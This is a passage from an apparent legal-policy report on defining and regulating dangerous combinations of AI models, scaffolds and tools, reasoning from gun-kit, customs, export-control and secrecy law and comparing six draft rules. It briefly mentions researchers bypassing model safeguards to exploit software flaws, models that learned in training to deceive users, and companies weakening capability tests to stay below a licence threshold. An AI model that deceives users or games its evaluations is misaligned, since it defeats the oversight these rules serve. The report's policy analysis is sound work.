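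Rules based on purpose are also limited because they apply only when somebody holds that purpose. They can extend to anyone who assists, as the structuring law does, and prosecutors charged Ratzlaf's wife and the casino employee along with him. A similar rule could cover an organiser who recruits people to pool small purchases of cold medicine. But if thirty people act independently and only the total is harmful, there is no common purpose to prove.

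It is also hard to say who should bear the duty. If thirty developers each plant 69.9 hectares of a bog, the first may do little damage and the thirtieth may destroy what is left, though both have done the same thing. Holding only the last responsible seems arbitrary, but holding all of them responsible would punish the first for events it could not foresee.

EU impact assessment can address the combined effects of unconnected projects because an authority approves projects in advance. The authority receives every application for the same area, so it can add up the effects without requiring any developer to know about the others. The burden on developers is also mild at first, since they have to supply information and wait for a decision. The Clean Air Act handles unconnected polluters similarly. It limits pollution in the air of a whole region and leaves each state to divide the necessary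 cuts among its sources.

Even so, an authority can only add up the kinds of activity that the law covers. The Commission also complained about intensive sheep grazing in the west of Ireland, which it said had affected 60,000 hectares and was causing serious damage. Many farmers shared the same land, and each could add a few animals. Ireland argued that it would be absurd to require permission for every extra sheep. The court accepted that the growth in sheep farming could harm the environment, but ruled that the Commission had not shown that such farming was a "project" under the directive, so the extra sheep did not count, whatever their total number.

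Much the same problem arises when strangers connect a public scaffold to openly released models. Each contribution may be too small or too ordinary for the law to cover, and people can combine them without applying for approval, so no official is in a position to count them together.

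## Kits, parts and compilations

Aggregation rules need quantities that can be added up, such as dollars, tons or hectares. Some laws instead treat certain sets of parts as the finished product. Under US law, a person who owns all the parts of a machine gun has a machine gun, even if they never assemble it. Other laws give a whole product the legal status of one of its parts.

### The parts of a machine gun

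The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxes certain weapons that Congress associated with gangsters and requires their registration. *National Firearms Act Definitions*, published by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the act, defines a machine gun to include any weapon that fires automatically and the frame or receiver of such a weapon, the part that houses the firing mechanism. The definition also covers parts in two ways.

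One rule covers parts for converting an ordinary gun into a machine gun. A set of parts counts as a machine gun if it was designed and intended for conversion, but a single part counts only if conversion is its sole purpose. Congress added single parts in 1986, according to the amendment notes on Justia.

The other covers "any combination of parts" from which someone can assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them all. Here the designer's intention doesn't matter, and the parts can be in different places.

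Before 1986 the law prohibited the sale of complete silencer kits, so some sellers offered incomplete ones. Congress responded by extending the definition of a silencer to include any part intended only for use in making one.

### A pistol that could become two rifles

The act also covers rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches, but not pistols or longer rifles. In 1985 the gun maker Thompson/Center Arms sold a pistol, the Contender, and a kit containing a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. In a few minutes, a buyer could fit both parts to make an ordinary long rifle, or fit only the stock and keep the pistol's 10-inch barrel, which made a regulated short-barrelled rifle.

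ATF told the company that the pistol and kit together were already a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the $200 tax on one set and sued for a refund. An appeals court agreed with the company that a firearm must exist "in fact, not in contemplation" (opinion on Justia).

In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), the Supreme Court also ruled for the company, but without a majority opinion. The lead opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rejected the appeals court's broad reasoning. Under that opinion, a set of parts that can make only a regulated weapon already counts as that weapon, and so does an ordinary gun packaged with parts whose only use is to convert it. The four dissenting justices would have counted any set that contained the necessary parts.

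The Contender kit was different because it had an obvious lawful use, for people who wanted both a pistol and a long rifle. The lead opinion found the statute ambiguous about such sets. A violation could mean ten years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the maker knew about the law. The opinion therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

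Justices Scalia and Thomas reached the same result more directly, noting that the definitions of machine guns and silencers mention combinations of parts but the definition of a rifle does not. Scalia also suggested that a maker could escape liability by carving a warning into the stock, which the lead opinion rejected as carrying lenity to the point of credulity. A programmer who publishes a hacking scaffold under a licence that forbids crime relies on a similar warning.

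Almost every dangerous combination of AI components resembles the Contender kit in that its parts also have legitimate uses. A university laboratory, for example, might use the three components described in the opening section for ordinary research. A court that followed the lead opinion would resolve any doubt about the law's meaning in the owner's favor. This rule of lenity applies only when the law is unclear, so legislators could still cover such a set with wording as plain as the machine-gun definition.

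In August 2026, the Justice Department let a Texas ruling limiting enforcement of the National Firearms Act take effect, according to *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful* (Deese, 2026).

### A pistol in 21 minutes

A separate law, the Gun Control Act of 1968, requires gun dealers to have a licence, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. It applies to any weapon that can fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire, and to the frame or receiver of such a weapon. Some companies began selling kits with an unfinished frame, claiming that the kits were not yet firearms. The guns built from them, known as "ghost guns", had no serial numbers. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

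In 2022 ATF issued a rule covering kits and partly finished frames that a buyer could readily complete. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) lists eight factors for deciding what "readily" means. Under the proposed wording in Small Arms Review, no single factor would be decisive. The table applies the factors to a kit and to a hypothetical AI system assembled from a public scaffold and an open-weight model.

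| Factor | Question about a gun kit | Scaffold and open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does completion take? | Often minutes |
| Ease | How difficult is it? | Usually a matter of following instructions |
| Expertise | What skills does it require? | Few, if a coding agent does the installation |
| Equipment | What tools does it require? | A computer, or rented GPUs |
| Availability | Are parts missing, and can the buyer easily get them? | The missing model may be a free download |
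| Expense | What does it cost? | Little to assemble, though perhaps a lot to run |
| Scope | How much must the buyer change? | Often only some settings |
| Feasibility | Could the work ruin the item? | No, because the user can copy the files again |

These factors distinguish a nearly finished pistol from a block of metal, but they are much less useful for classifying software, because most software components are easy to connect. A readiness test for AI would therefore cover both a dangerous system and the coding agent that repaired the checkout page, unless the test also required a particular result.

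In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven justices to two that the Gun Control Act can cover some kits, rejecting the challengers' argument that it never could. The majority considered Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

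The majority first had to decide whether the kit was a "weapon". It reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one when its purpose is obvious, as when a friend calls a box of parts from IKEA a table. The act also names starter guns, which fire blanks at races, as weapons. An unskilled person can convert a starter gun to fire bullets in less than an hour, so the majority used that as its standard for "readily". The kit met this standard because it was no harder to complete.

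This yardstick is more useful than the list of factors because it gives people a real object for comparison. But the court did not say how much harder to build a kit could be before it fell outside the act, a problem it compared to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap remains. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so one kit that the act clearly covered was enough to defeat them, and the court left harder kits for later cases.

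### Objections to the readiness test

Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that a kit is not a weapon until someone finishes it. A dismantled rifle usually has a working frame and needs only assembly, whereas the buyer of a kit must also cut and drill. Congress had put the words "readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames, and Thomas thought ATF had in effect added them to the second.

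Thomas also objected that the rule let ATF consider the tools, instructions and marketing sold with an unfinished frame. Two identical pieces of metal could have a different legal status because one came with a jig, a guide that shows where to drill. The majority left this question open. His objection has some force as a reading of the word "frame", but it is a weak argument against regulating combinations, because a jig makes the same piece of metal much easier to finish. A scaffold's configuration files can likewise make a model much easier to turn into a working system.

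His warning about the consequences of this reasoning is more serious for AI. An owner can convert an AR-15, a very popular semi-automatic rifle, into a machine gun with cheap pieces of metal. If the law treated an object as anything it could easily become, millions of owners might be committing a crime. The majority replied that machine guns come under a different statute and that the government had disclaimed any such reading. A general-purpose model can become part of far more things than a rifle can, so an AI law would need a firmer limit than an official's assurance.

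Justice Alito, the other dissenter, accepted that the act covered the nearly complete kit but doubted that one valid example should be enough to save the whole rule.

Justice Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, still worried about the unclear boundary. He noted that most violations are crimes only if the seller knows the conduct is unlawful. But a seller who fails to check a buyer's background need only know the facts to be guilty, so an honest seller who misjudged a kit might have no defence under the statute. Justice Sotomayor was less concerned, because a manufacturer can send ATF a product and ask for a decision before selling it.

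On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas, whose earlier decision the Supreme Court had overturned, held the same provisions unconstitutional. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had considered only whether ATF had the authority to make the rule. O'Connor found that the provisions violated the right to bear arms and were too vague. According to TechSpot, he thought the eight factors left people unsure when a piece of plastic became a firearm and gave officials too much discretion.

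ATF had anticipated the complaint about vagueness, and pointed out in its rulemaking that courts had repeatedly upheld the word "readily" in the machine-gun definition. The Vermont Legislature's *DOJ and ATF Rules and Regulations Readily Converted Definition* (2024) reproduces the text. O'Connor's order is also narrow. The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* reports that the order protects one manufacturer, a gun-rights group and that group's members, and covers four products. The right to bear arms would not block a readiness test for AI, but the vagueness argument could, especially if the law carried criminal penalties.

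### Unassembled goods at the border

Customs officers have faced this problem for longer, because finished goods and parts often carry different duties. Thomas cited a 1912 case in which the Supreme Court let an importer of pearls drilled for a necklace pay a lower duty than the one on strung pearls.

Most countries now classify imports under the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. Its General Rule 2(a) treats a complete article that arrives unassembled as the finished article. A boxed bicycle therefore counts as a bicycle, even if it is hard to assemble. The rule also covers an incomplete article that already has the "essential character" of the finished one, such as a bicycle without a saddle. Customs officers classify the goods as they arrive, so they don't have to estimate the buyer's skill.

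Importers can respond by sending the parts separately. In 2005 China tried to prevent this for cars, which it taxed at 25% when imported whole, compared with about 10% for parts. If a manufacturer's imported parts made up enough of a finished car, China charged 25% on them, even if they arrived in different shipments. The European Union, the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2008. The charge did not count as a customs duty, because it depended on what a factory did with the parts after they entered the country.

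The Chinese rule identified which parts ended up together, because each car maker had to register its models and report the imported content. It failed because it discriminated against foreign parts. An AI regulator would find the tracing harder, because a person can download a model and a scaffold at different times and nobody has to register the combination.

### When one part decides the status of the whole

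American export controls can follow a part into a product made abroad. Suppose a German company builds a $100,000 machine containing $20,000 of American parts that would need a licence to go to the machine's destination. The controlled share is

20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20%.

For most destinations the US rules apply only above 25%, so the company can ignore them. For a few countries under embargo or accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran, the threshold is 10%, so the rules apply to the whole machine. For some sensitive parts, the rules apply at any percentage.

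These limits spare foreign manufacturers from having to seek American permission because of a minor component. But price is a poor measure of what a part contributes. If the company put the same $20,000 of parts into a $200,000 machine, the share would fall to 10% and the machine would no longer exceed either limit, though the parts would be just as capable. Price would be an even worse measure for AI, because the most important component may be a model that anyone can download for free.

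The State Department applies a stricter rule to parts on its list of military items. A listed part stays under military export controls after someone builds it into a civilian product, however small its share of the product's value. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule, because officials look through the finished product to the part inside. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that it had exported airliners containing a listed motion sensor, which cost less than $2,000, without the right licences.

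A see-through rule is easy to apply to anything that contains a listed part, but it encourages manufacturers to avoid such parts. European companies began advertising satellites as free of American military components. A similar AI law could cover every system that contains a listed model, but it would not cover a system built entirely from unlisted models, and it would give developers a reason to build one.

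### "Specially designed" after 2013

Export lists also cover many unnamed parts by controlling anything "specially designed" for a listed item. The prosecution's package theory in the Matrix Churchill case depended on similar words. For years the American regulations mostly left the phrase undefined, so exporters had to guess how much the designer's intention mattered. A reform that took effect in October 2013 defined the phrase with a two-stage test.

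The first stage is deliberately broad. It covers an item whose development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance, and any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. The second stage releases much of this, including ordinary screws and washers, parts equivalent to those in an uncontrolled product already in production, and parts that the developer designed for general use or for both controlled and uncontrolled products.

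Suppose an engineer designs a bracket for a fighter aircraft. The first stage catches it, but the second releases it if an airliner in production uses an equivalent bracket. An exporter who relies on the original design purpose must have documents from the time of development, such as a marketing plan or a design brief. This makes intention easier to judge, because officials can read dated records instead of relying on what the company says years later.

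The same method would sort some AI components well. A scaffold written only to run attacks with one listed model would be specially designed for that model, while a general coding scaffold would be released from control. But the release depends on the purpose of development, so the general scaffold would stay released even after other people found a dangerous use for it, and only the catch-all clause could then control it.

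### Machinery that works as one

EU product safety law focuses more on the company that joins the parts. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, covers machines that someone has arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole". If the filler, capper and conveyor in a bottling line work towards one result under a common control system, the line itself counts as a machine, even if each of them has its own safety approval. Whoever assembles the line must assess the risks of the whole, including those that arise where two machines meet.

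The directive has a separate category for partly completed machinery, which cannot perform a specific task by itself. An industrial robot arm without a gripper or a welding head usually falls into it. The arm's maker can't assess every risk, because the risks depend on what the buyer attaches. The maker must provide assembly instructions and a declaration that lists the safety requirements the arm already meets. The arm may not go into service until someone has declared the finished machine safe.

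A model without tools is in a similar position to the robot arm. Under a rule of this kind, each vendor in case 2 would tell the start-up what it had and had not tested, and the start-up would have to test the combination. The EU's AI Act requires something like this only when the system's purpose is high-risk. Machinery law requires a risk assessment for every machine, whether or not anyone has listed its purpose.

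This works because factories are easy to find, have insurers and employ people who can sue. It also depends on the assembler wanting a safe product. The assessment covers foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard, but it won't stop someone who is assembling a weapon.

### Secrets made from public facts

The closest existing rule to one on joint capability comes from government secrecy. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that would qualify for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, a lorry's route, its departure time and the name of its cargo handler might each be harmless, but together they could show when a nuclear weapon will be on a public road.

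The test has the same structure as the inequality in the opening section. It also excludes sets that are only as revealing as their most sensitive document. An official has to identify the new relationship, so size alone does not make a set of documents secret.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An agency can discipline an employee who combines the wrong documents, but an outsider who combines public facts has usually broken no rule. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student in Virginia, used public sources to map the fibre-optic cables that connected American businesses. Some officials thought the map should be secret but had no straightforward way to make it so. Gorman and his university agreed to withhold the sensitive details.

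In 1979 the government had gone to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a stronger law, the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who works them out. A judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared soon afterwards.

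Both episodes show that a ban can do little once the parts are public, because others can repeat the work. Gorman and Morland needed months of research, which limited how many people would try. A model with a search tool removes much of that labour.

### Closeness, design and lawful use

Most of these rules consider how close the parts are to the finished thing, what they were designed for, and whether they have a substantial lawful use. Courts and regulators weigh these factors very differently. The Contender kit could be made into a short-barrelled rifle in minutes, yet its lawful use decided the case. The Polymer80 kit also had a lawful use, since hobbyists may build pistols at home, but that did not exempt it.

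The difference lies partly in what the law regulates. A Contender owner could use the whole kit without ever making a regulated weapon, whereas the Polymer80 kit was for making a pistol, which the act regulates even if the owner has no criminal purpose. A lawful use therefore matters most when it results in a product the law does not regulate. If an AI law regulated all systems able to break into computer networks, it would cover a security company's system despite the company's good intentions, though those intentions could help the company obtain a licence.

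How close the link to harm must be also depends on what the law imposes. Machinery law has no exemption for useful machines, and hardly anyone objects, because the assembler only has to assess and fix risks. A similar duty to test an AI system could apply to combinations with many lawful uses. A prison sentence for possessing the same combination would need a much closer link to harm, such as parts with no other use or proof that the owner intended harm.

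## Candidate legal definitions tested on the same cases

A legislator regulating dangerous combinations of AI components could adapt almost any of these older legal devices. Six short drafts make the options easier to compare.

- Compute rule: This law covers a general-purpose model if the training behind it, whoever did it, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The last company to add at least 10²⁴ FLOP must test the model for dangerous capabilities and report the results.
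- System test: Before operating an AI system that can call tools, a person must test it, as assembled, on the regulator's list of dangerous tasks, or rely on a published test of a closely similar system. If it succeeds in at least half of its attempts, the operator needs a licence.
- Catch-all: No one may connect components of an AI system, or supply them as goods, software or a hosted service, knowing that someone intends to use them, alone or with others, for a mass-casualty weapon or a serious cyberattack. The regulator may also notify a supplier that a particular supply needs a licence.
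- Schedule: The regulator must list components that give substantial help with such attacks, such as specialised biological design models. Suppliers of a listed component must verify and record each customer, and holders must record which models can call it.
- Pooling rule: All models, tools and agents that one person controls, and that pass work to one another, count as one system. The person must test the system and keep logs if it uses more than 10²¹ FLOP of inference compute in 30 days.
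- Company rule: A company that, with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must assess and report the catastrophic risks of all its AI activities.

### Where the drafts come from

The compute rule takes its limit from the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's proposal, but it also counts training by earlier companies. It would therefore cover Birch, the invented company that escaped California's law by improving another company's model. The minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP, adapted from a suggestion by Williams and colleagues, exempts hobbyists who adjust a large model slightly. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Michigan bill uses spending instead and would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million for all their models in the previous 12 months.

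The system test was devised for this comparison. The nearest proposal is in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, where Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write and update a capability-based definition. That definition would still apply to models.

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf proposed using catch-all export controls for AI. This draft extends their idea to domestic supply and cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, is a partial precedent for the schedule. The order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general reporting threshold. The customer checks come from drug precursor law, and this report adapts them to AI components.

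The pooling rule is also constructed, though parts of it exist elsewhere. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors inside AI companies check how each company divides all its computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes. The proposal is meant to slow the development of stronger models, but the auditors would need much the same records as the pooling rule requires.

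The company rule follows *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), whose sample text uses the same $1 billion a year. Ball's separate draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, sets the limit at $1 billion over 36 months, which would cover a company that spends $400 million a year. The statute combines the spending of companies under common control and treats 25% of the voting interests as enough for control.

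Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a related bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its heavier duties start at $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, counting affiliates, and $50 million of revenue. But they apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend billions on models just below that limit and have no duties under the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the regulator could raise the limit but not lower it, even if smaller models became more dangerous. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Eleven other AI measures or versions may move first, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none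 had reached the House floor.

### Results for the four cases

Suppose each model in the four cases took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The components can carry out the dangerous task only together. The first table shows who would have a duty under each draft.

| Draft | Case 1: a company runs many copies of its own model with tools | Case 2: a start-up joins two vendors' models | Case 3: a person uses several services separately | Case 4: strangers join a public scaffold to open models |
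|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | The company, for its model | Each vendor, for its own model | Each model's developer | Each model's publisher |
| System test | The company, for the whole system | The start-up, for the whole system | Each provider, for its own service | Each person who runs the combination |
| Catch-all | Anyone who knows of a planned attack | A vendor or the start-up, if it knows | The person, and any provider that knows | A user who plans an attack, but rarely the publisher |
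| Schedule | The company, if it uses a listed tool | The supplier and the start-up, if a part is on the list | The supplier of any listed service | The publisher of any listed component |
| Pooling rule | The company, above the compute limit | The start-up, above the limit | The person, above the limit | Each user above the limit |
| Company rule | The company, if it spends enough | The vendors, if they spend enough | Large providers only | Large model publishers only |

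The second table shows what a regulator would have to find out and which harmless activities each draft would burden.

| Draft | What the regulator must observe | Innocent activity it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | Training records and cloud bills | Large models that pose little danger |
| System test | How the finished system performs | Ordinary coding agents, until someone publishes a test |
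| Catch-all | What a supplier or user knew | Little, though nervous suppliers may refuse honest customers |
| Schedule | Who holds listed components | University laboratories and security firms |
| Pooling rule | Who controls which agents, and how much they compute | Large software and mathematics projects |
| Company rule | Company accounts and internal risk reports | Harmless work at very large companies |

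All six drafts can apply to Case 1, but they require different things. Under the compute rule, the company tests its model once and can then run 700 copies without any further duty. Under the system test, it must test the copies working together. The pooling rule does the same once they use enough inference compute. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, the limit corresponds to

10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁹ tokens,

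or 5 million tokens for each of a thousand copies. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an outside customer would pay $25,000 for that much use. A bank rewriting its old software could easily exceed the limit. So did the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, on the same assumption about size. Yet 50 agents that each processed 5 million tokens would use only 5% of it, and that might be enough for an attack. The limit is therefore better at finding large projects than dangerous ones.

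In Case 2, only the system test and the pooling rule reliably make the start-up measure what the combination does. However, the start-up probably cannot calculate its FLOP for the pooling rule, because it does not know how many parameters the vendors' models have. Vendors would have to state on each bill how much compute was used, or the law would have to count tokens instead. The schedule might apply if one of the models is a specialised biological model, but it would not cover two general-purpose models and a scaffold, because none of these is on the list.

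Case 4 is the hardest for every draft. A duty on the person who joins the parts works for honest users, who can look up a published test, but an attacker will ignore it, so the most useful duty applies before publishers release the models. The compute rule imposes such a duty for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not for models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. The rule would work better if it required publishers to test with the best public scaffolds.

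### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target companies rather than models, because models change too fast and are hard to tell apart. Developers make new models by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding old ones, so a rule requiring a report on each "new model" must say when a change is large enough to count. They propose instead that a covered company report regularly on all its models and systems, and disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability. Such decisions explicitly include integrating an existing model into a new system.

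They also give two examples of joint capability. In the first, a developer runs dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel. Together they may be as dangerous as one large model, although each took less compute to train. In the second, a developer has a highly capable agent that knows no secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows such data. Each model may be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. A company-wide assessment can cover both examples without a legal definition of a combination.

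Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with bank supervision. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI companies resemble banks in this respect, since a change to a scaffold or to internal security can alter the risk from a model without any retraining. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, support a similar approach for a different reason. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to write a rule for each, so they would require companies to identify and manage their own risks. They warn that the regulator would need enough money and very skilled staff.

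A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard such arrangements in company, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be easy to notice because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Their argument seems right for the leading companies.

The more serious objection is that small assemblers fall outside the definition. The start-up in Case 2 might spend $2 million a year, and someone who publishes a scaffold might spend nothing. Even a fairly large developer could fall outside it. Renting the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs an estimated $140 million, so a company could pay for seven runs in a year and spend $980 million, though wages would probably take it over the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities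 spread widely, and for companies behind the frontier they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need supervision.

This limitation matters more for joint capability than for single models, because a small company cannot train a frontier model cheaply but can rent two and connect them in an afternoon. The company rule covers Case 1 very well and should make the vendors in Case 2 think about likely combinations, but it places no duty on the person who makes the combination.

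### Regulating uses

Another school would regulate what people do with AI rather than its components. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, do not take sides, but they offer a principle that supports this approach, that a rule works better the more precisely legislators identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. The same scaffold can repair a shop's website or attack a hospital, and a rule against attacks would restrict only the attack. The rule would also apply however the attacker assembled the system, so nobody would have to define a combination.

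The usual reply concerns compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, insurance, education or other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. If 100,000 businesses each spent $2,000 on this paperwork, the total would be $200 million, the same as ten developers spending $20 million each.

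This is a strong argument against duties that begin with ordinary use. It is much weaker against a prohibition on serious attacks, which barely burdens honest businesses. The catch-all is a use-based rule of this narrower kind. Its main weakness is that it applies only after somebody forms a plan and somebody else learns of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, and would have trouble even detecting the deception.

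Rules for downstream companies can also change what developers do. In a recent mathematical model, described by one of its creators in Fast Company Middle East, a general-purpose developer and an application company each choose how much to spend on safety and performance. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the application company can backfire. The model does not measure the effects of any actual law, but it is a reason not to put every duty on the start-up in Case 2 and none on its vendors.

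Use-based rules also tend to examine one application at a time. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht compares this to reviewing a single smartphone, which would not have revealed smartphones' suspected effects on teenagers' mental health because those effects come from many devices and services together. Leicht prefers rules aimed at companies, data and computing power, and accepts that some preventable harms would occur as a result.

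### Fair notice and the letter to Anthropic

The catch-all's notice power has been used on a large scale once in AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. It ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

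The letter shows how quickly a notice can work. Officials needed no compute limit, list or test, and the models were unavailable within days of their release. It also shows why companies fear such powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* criticises the government for acting through a secret letter without warning, and questions whether answering a foreign customer's question counts as exporting a model. Mayer Brown notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it covered foreigners everywhere. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the responsible bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

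Better drafting could answer much of this. The catch-all here expressly covers hosted services, which avoids arguments about the meaning of "export", and it limits each notice to a particular supply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, the company could demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy. The same safeguards would suit a notice about a combination. They would slow officials down only slightly, because a provisional order could still take effect before the hearing if the danger was imminent.

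Vagueness is a greater problem for the system test and the pooling rule. An operator may not know whether another system is "closely similar", or whether two departments' agents "pass work to one another" when one reads the other's reports. A judge found the eight-factor test for gun kits too vague partly because of similar uncertainties. A regulator could publish examples, answer questions in advance and treat honest mistakes as civil matters. The compute rule and the company rule need these measures much less, since a company can check a number.

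The system test also gives a company that wants to avoid a licence a reason to run the test badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about any rule that takes effect only once a developer finds a dangerous property. Making the test compulsory would stop companies from skipping it, but they could still keep the score below 50% by using a weak scaffold or a small inference budget. The regulator would have to set minimum test conditions and repeat some of the tests itself.

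### Freedom to publish and open-source developers

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, although the government may regulate what code does more easily than what it expresses. Courts have also blocked overly broad laws on AI-generated content. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes, which judges thought could deter parody and satire.

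This objection is strongest against the schedule. A supplier cannot verify everyone who downloads a public file, so listing a component would in practice ban its publication. Regulators could limit the customer checks to hosted services and tools built to order, which would avoid most of the constitutional problem but leave published copies uncontrolled. They could still ban publication of a few exceptionally dangerous biological models, but each ban would need strong evidence of the danger. The objection is weaker against the catch-all, under which publishing a general scaffold is lawful unless the author knows of a planned attack.

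Open-source developers would also struggle with the cost of testing if the system test applied to authors. A volunteer who published a 90-line scaffold would have to test it with every model that might run it. The draft avoids this by placing the duty on whoever operates the system. Similarly, in lawsuits under Ball's draft statute, courts would have to consider whether a person had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the system when it caused the harm. The start-up in Case 2 usually has that control, but the scaffold's author in Case 4 does not.

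The compute rule also raises the question of whether to count training that a company obtained for free. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving open resources out of the total but counting a larger model that a developer uses to teach a smaller one. If "open resources" includes published weights, the exclusion would reopen part of the gap. Suppose Alder published its model, which took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Birch added 2 × 10²⁵. Excluding Alder's training would reduce Birch's total from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵. That still exceeds the draft's limit, but if Birch had added only 5 × 10²⁴, its total would not. It seems better to count the training behind published weights and rely on the 10²⁴ minimum to protect small developers.

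The regulatory burden of a lower limit depends on how many models it covers. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A regulator could easily handle about 18 models. But Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of over 200 models above 10²⁶ alone by 2030. The rule would therefore need either a higher limit by then or very light initial duties.

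### Shared records between AI providers

Case 3 shows which drafts need providers to share information. The compute rule and the company rule work without sharing because each developer assesses only its own models, but this also means they reveal nothing about the person's whole task. The schedule works without sharing if one of the services is a listed tool, since its supplier has to check the customer. The catch-all works without sharing if a single provider happens to see enough to recognise the plan. The pooling rule depends almost entirely on sharing, because no single provider can add up the total and the person will not report it.

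Ansari reviews proposals for computing providers to identify their customers, as banks do, and keep records for regulators. These rules are fairly easy to apply to training, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. They are harder to apply to inference, because providers receive enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other software, and one user can spread requests over many false identities. Monitoring each request also invades privacy much more than recording each training run.

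False alarms would be a problem even if providers could identify every customer perfectly. Suppose AI services have 100 million customers, 1,000 of whom are dividing an attack among several providers, and a matching system flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 attackers and about 100,000 honest people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be an attacker. Freezing every flagged account would penalize innocent people, as the tax agents did when they seized shopkeepers' deposits.

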